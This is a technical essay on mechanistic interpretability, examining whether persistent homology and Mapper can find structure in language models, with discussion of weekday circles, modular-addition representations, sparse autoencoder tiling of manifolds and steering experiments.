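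Three tokens from GPT-2 illustrate the possible outcomes. The neighbourhood of the token "#" passes both the manifold test and the fiber-bundle test, and has an estimated dimension of about 53. Another token fails the manifold test but passes the fiber-bundle test, and the dollar sign fails both. The paper uses a significance level of 0.001, so testing each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens once would produce about 50 false rejections even if every neighbourhood were a manifold. The conclusion therefore depends on how many tokens fail.

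This test counts neighbours instead of computing homology, but its result affects how far one can trust barcodes of the same table. Where the manifold model fails, guarantees such as the one by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger no longer apply. The stability theorem still applies because it doesn't depend on where the points come from. A barcode of the vocabulary therefore still reliably summarises the distances between tokens, even if there is no smooth surface whose holes it could count.

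## Circular features, linear methods and sparse dictionaries

A single concept can have a clean shape even if a model's whole vocabulary does not. Days of the week and months of the year repeat, so a model might place them around a closed curve. This should be the best case for persistent homology, because an H1 bar records a loop, which a single direction cannot represent. However, researchers found the best-known loops in language models using clustering and PCA.

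### Finding the weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like dog breeds with one direction each. A circle is irreducible. If its radius is 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0, so the two are not independent.

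Their search had four steps:

1. Cluster the directions in an SAE's dictionary by cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the model's activations using only the directions in one cluster.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and project them onto pairs of components.
4. Look for circles by eye, or score each projection for irreducibility.

In GPT-2, this revealed weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, it revealed weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was active. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th by their irreducibility scores.

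None of these steps computes a barcode. The simplest version of the clustering links directions whose similarity exceeds a threshold and takes the connected components, which amounts to computing H0 at one threshold. The irreducibility scores do not test for a hole. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would also score well, because their coordinates are dependent and few of them lie near any one line.

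### Moving a model around the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, even though it also has the circles.

For the intervention, they trained a linear probe to map the first five principal components of the day's activation to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that only the plane of the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt with the other day.

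The plane found by clustering SAE directions worked nearly as well as the trained probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the difference between the original and new answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe (lower is better). The plane also transferred better between layers. At layer 6, the layer 8 plane still gave −2.32, while the layer 8 probe gave 0.03.

These experiments show that the plane contains the information the model needs, but not that the model calculates by rotating around the circle. When Engels and colleagues tried positions all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle, so the plane was divided into wedges. A model that only recognises seven separate directions would also produce wedges.

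Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, rather than the period of 12 that the circle of months would suggest.

### What a barcode can certify

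Suppose a researcher averages each weekday's activations into a single point. The barcode of the seven points depends on their arrangement.

| Arrangement | Nearest neighbours join at | H1 loop |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 to 1.95 |
| All √2 apart | 1.41 | none |
| Evenly spaced on a half-circle of radius 1 | 0.52 | none |

On the circle, each day joins its neighbours at a distance of 0.87. At 1.56 it also joins the days two steps away, and the resulting triangles form a band around the hole. The hole fills at 1.95, when the remaining pairs join.

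Equidistant points produce no loop in persistent homology because all the edges and triangles enter the filtration at the same scale. The days of the week would be equidistant if the model represented them as vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. One could still project those seven points onto a plane where they form a regular heptagon in calendar order, and onto other planes where they form one in any other order. A probe trained with the labels can find such a plane, so a neat circle in its output is weak evidence that the model arranges the days in a circle. Even with five inputs, if these described only differences between the days, a probe could explain on average five-sixths of the variance of a randomly shuffled week. The PCA plots are better evidence because PCA doesn't use the order of the days.

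A half-circle looks curved in a plot, but its ends are too far apart to form a loop. Projection can hide such a gap. Engels and colleagues describe the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 as circular, although 1999 has no obvious reason to be next to 1900. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) lists years in Llama-3.1-8B as a helix, which looks like a circle from one end although its ends never meet. A barcode computed from all the activation dimensions could distinguish a circle from a helix.

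With only seven labelled points, a simpler check than persistent homology is enough. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) computed the shortest closed tour through the averages for the seven days of the week, using distances in the full activation space. The tour visited the days in calendar order, which would happen by chance once in 360 times. Points on a half-circle would also pass this test, but comparing the distance from Sunday to Monday with the other 20 distances would show whether the days form a closed loop. Persistent homology becomes more useful when there are many points and no labels.

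### Seven states or a continuous ring?

A loop through seven points does not show that the positions between them mean anything. With many activations, the barcode can hint at whether they do, because the loop starts near 0 for a densely filled ring of radius 1 and near 0.87 for seven tight, evenly spaced clusters on that ring. But only an intervention can show how a position between two days affects the model's behavior.

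Engels and colleagues suggested that positions between days on the circle represent time of day. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

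They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the weekday circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents time of day, but almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

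As a prompt became more evenly divided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle by 21 to 27 percent but stayed close to one day's direction, so these prompts did not fill the gaps between days either.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, the model's output changed in steps. Small movements had little effect near each day's position and much more between days. The same pattern held inside and outside the ring, so they describe the structure as seven spokes. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, changed the output more smoothly. Smooth results from steering in later layers, such as Bhalla and colleagues' results between Wednesday and Thursday at layer 19, are therefore weak evidence for a continuous ring.

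Part of the step pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words themselves, although a weaker pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues removed them. Weekdays are also discrete, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, could behave differently.

### Why raw activations hide loops

An activation represents many things at once, and their contributions add up. Suppose one feature is a circle with angle θ, another is a circle with angle φ, and they lie in planes at right angles to each other. The activation is then

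$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi)$$

If the two angles vary independently, the point cloud is a torus, with Betti numbers (1, 2, 1). Each additional circle adds a dimension, so at ten samples per circle, $n$ circles require $10^n$ points. Since computing loops is practical for a few thousand points, even four independent circles, which require 10,000, are too many.

Features are also inactive most of the time. Activations for words unrelated to weekdays have no component in the weekday plane, so they can end up at the centre of the circle. As with the corners of a square, a single point there shortens the loop's bar, from 0.87–1.95 to 0.87–1.00 for the seven evenly spaced days.

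Choosing only weekday tokens and the right plane doesn't solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues took about 50,000 excerpts of web text that each end in a weekday and projected the activations onto the weekday plane. Activations for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 times the ring's radius, close to the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. The preceding text had shifted the whole ring by a different amount in each excerpt. To remove this shift, they replaced the weekday in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared, but this method requires knowing in advance which words belong together.

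Bhalla and colleagues prove a related limit for dictionaries whose entries are landmark points instead of directions. If several shapes are well separated, linking nearby landmarks puts each shape in its own connected piece, and a Vietoris–Rips complex can recover its topology. But when the shapes are added together, each landmark represents a combination of points, one from each shape. For two circles of radius 1 in planes at right angles, every accurate landmark is about 1 away from both circles, so no subset of the landmarks traces out either circle.

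Researchers therefore have to separate features before computing a barcode. They can do this by varying one concept in otherwise fixed prompts, by grouping neurons, or by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Circles in networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is a small problem whose features researchers know how to separate. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 59. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer trained on this kind of task and found that it represents numbers as angles on several circles. Each circle has its own frequency $f$, and the number $a$ has the angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/59$ on it.

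Zhong and colleagues then described two ways to combine the circles. In the Clock, the network adds the two angles, which gives another point on a circle. In the Pizza, it adds the two vectors, which gives

$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

The length of this vector depends on the difference between the angles and ranges from nearly 0 to 2, so the points fill a disc.

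Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, used persistent homology to compare networks that supposedly learn different algorithms. They trained 100 networks for each combination of four architectures and one to three layers. They used a Fourier transform to find each neuron's main frequency, grouped the neurons by frequency, and ran Ripser on each group's values for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

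| Shape | Betti numbers | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | (1, 0, 0) | First layer of the Clock and Pizza transformers and of a simple network that adds the two input vectors |
| Torus | (1, 2, 1) | First layer of a network that receives the two vectors side by side |
| Circle | (1, 1, 0) | Later layers and output |

The representations in transformers thought to use the Clock algorithm had nearly the same shapes as those in transformers thought to use the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both groups of transformers learn essentially the same representation.

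Topology works well here because the features are isolated and the possible shapes are known. But the shapes followed from a formula for individual neurons, so the barcodes were used to test a prediction rather than discover the structure. PCA could also distinguish the disc from the torus in the plotted examples. Two components explained more than 99 percent of the disc's variance, while the torus needed four components with about 25 percent each.

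Homology was unreliable at distinguishing a disc from a circle, which is where it should help most, since both are flat. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hand-checked outputs that had been classified as discs, each one had a hole too small for the method to detect. A histogram of distances from the centre would be a simple alternative.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a circle

Language models have no known frequencies to sort neurons by, so SAEs are the usual way to separate features. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold such as a circle:

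- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of directions spans the shape's subspace, and the same group is active at every point.
- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own part of the shape, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many redundant directions cover overlapping parts.

They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. They count two directions as enough to capture a circle, because it spans a plane. However, SAE coefficients usually cannot be negative, so two directions reach only the wedge between them. A circle centred on the origin then needs at least three directions, unless a constant offset moves it into that wedge.

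In a synthetic test, they summed four shapes at a time from a collection of 48 and trained SAEs with 512 directions. Capture scores peaked when the SAE used about four directions per input, an average of one per active shape. One direction is too few to capture a circle by their own definition, so partial capture must also raise the score.

The real SAEs, trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, were mostly in the dilution regime. Reconstructions of a concept kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the dimension of its subspace. Individual directions responded, for example, to a particular weekday or to years with the same last digit. Inspecting the directions one at a time would not show that the weekdays form a circle.

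Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why SAEs might spend so many directions on one shape. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ directions, the SAE has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature and $N$ the size of the dictionary. A simple on-or-off feature needs one direction and gains nothing from a second. A circle can keep gaining. In a small experiment, SAEs reduced their loss by dividing a circle among dozens of directions.

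Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of dictionary directions used for that feature. The number of features the SAE finds then grows in proportion to the total number of directions, $N$, if $\beta > \alpha$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta < \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, a dictionary of one million directions would find about 100,000 features, up to a constant factor. In one simulation, a single very common manifold used so many directions that an SAE with 100 million found only 3 million features.

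Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs have this problem. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra directions. The weekday feature varies this way too, since its first principal component measures intensity, so it may not absorb many directions.

The number of directions also affects any barcode computed from the dictionary itself. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can represent every point on a circle, but their barcode has no loop because they are equidistant. Twenty-four evenly spaced directions produce a loop that lasts from distance 0.26 to 1.73. Training a larger SAE on the same model could therefore make a loop appear. Barcodes of the reconstructed activations should be more stable. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of different SAEs matched poorly, but their responses to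 points on the same manifold matched well.

### Grouping directions that belong together

Clustering by cosine similarity can miss parts of a manifold, because directions on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions by when they are active. They set $s_i$ to 1 if direction $i$ is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

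$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often a direction is active on its own, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two directions. A positive link means they tend to be active together, as in capture, and a negative link means they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. The method searches for groups with strong links of either sign.

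In a test on nine directions, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising links separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. The probability that one direction is active given that another is active also worked well, so the Ising model may be more elaborate than necessary. The test was small, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekday circle with cosine similarity.

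Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unfamiliar group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. People hope topology will lead to discoveries like this, but this one came from co-activation statistics. The steering experiments covered temperature, age, years, colours and days, but not this new group.

### Mapper graphs of GPT-2's features

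*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the most direct attempt to organise an SAE dictionary with a topological tool. It applies a variant of Mapper to features from OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small and labels each node with the words that most often activate its features.

One part of the largest connected piece is a chain of three groups about relationships. The first includes phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second includes verbs such as "connect", "belong" and "contribute", and the third includes phrases such as "in conjunction with" and "according to". The essay interprets this as a progression from conceptual to more explicit relationships. Another part of the graph is Y-shaped.

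These interpretations are hard to test. People can find a theme in many lists of related words, and the essay includes no comparison with chains drawn at random from the same features. A list of each feature's nearest neighbours might show the same groups without Mapper.

A later graph, built from the dictionary directions themselves, contained a large group of features that respond to the previous token. Most of these features had misleading automatically generated descriptions. One of the essay's contributors suggests in a comment that a single attention head may produce or use all of them, or that the model reserves a subspace for this information. Switching off individual heads would test the first idea, but the contributor says that this has not been checked.

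### Has topology found a structure first?

No published study seems to have discovered a structure inside a language model with persistent homology or Mapper and then confirmed it by intervention.

| Structure | How researchers found it | Role of topology | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles | Clustering SAE directions, then PCA | None | Moving the activation around the circle changes the answer |
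| Shapes in modular addition | Reverse-engineering and a formula for neurons | Tested the predicted shapes | Not part of the topological test |
| Measurement uncertainty | Co-activation of SAE directions | None | None reported |
| Previous-token group | Mapper | Grouped the features | None reported |

Outside language models, the closest case is the circle of edge detectors in convolutional filters. Topological analysis identified this circle, but the follow-up experiments built it into new networks and did not alter it in trained ones.

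Researchers have lacked a way to turn a bar into something they can manipulate. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) offers one based on persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology that can give every point an angle around a detected loop. The method then compares those angles with a list of circular variables supplied by the researcher and identifies which of them, if any, explains the loop. Steering experiments also need an angle for every activation.

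The 1,000 GPT-2 clusters from Engels and colleagues would be a good place to try this. They were unsure why they had not found more interpretable features, and some high-scoring clusters may contain loops that nobody recognised. One could rank the clusters by how their longest H1 bar compares with that of Gaussian data with the same covariance, and see whether the three known circles move up from 9th, 28th and 15th place. Steering along the strongest unlabelled loops would then show whether the model uses them.
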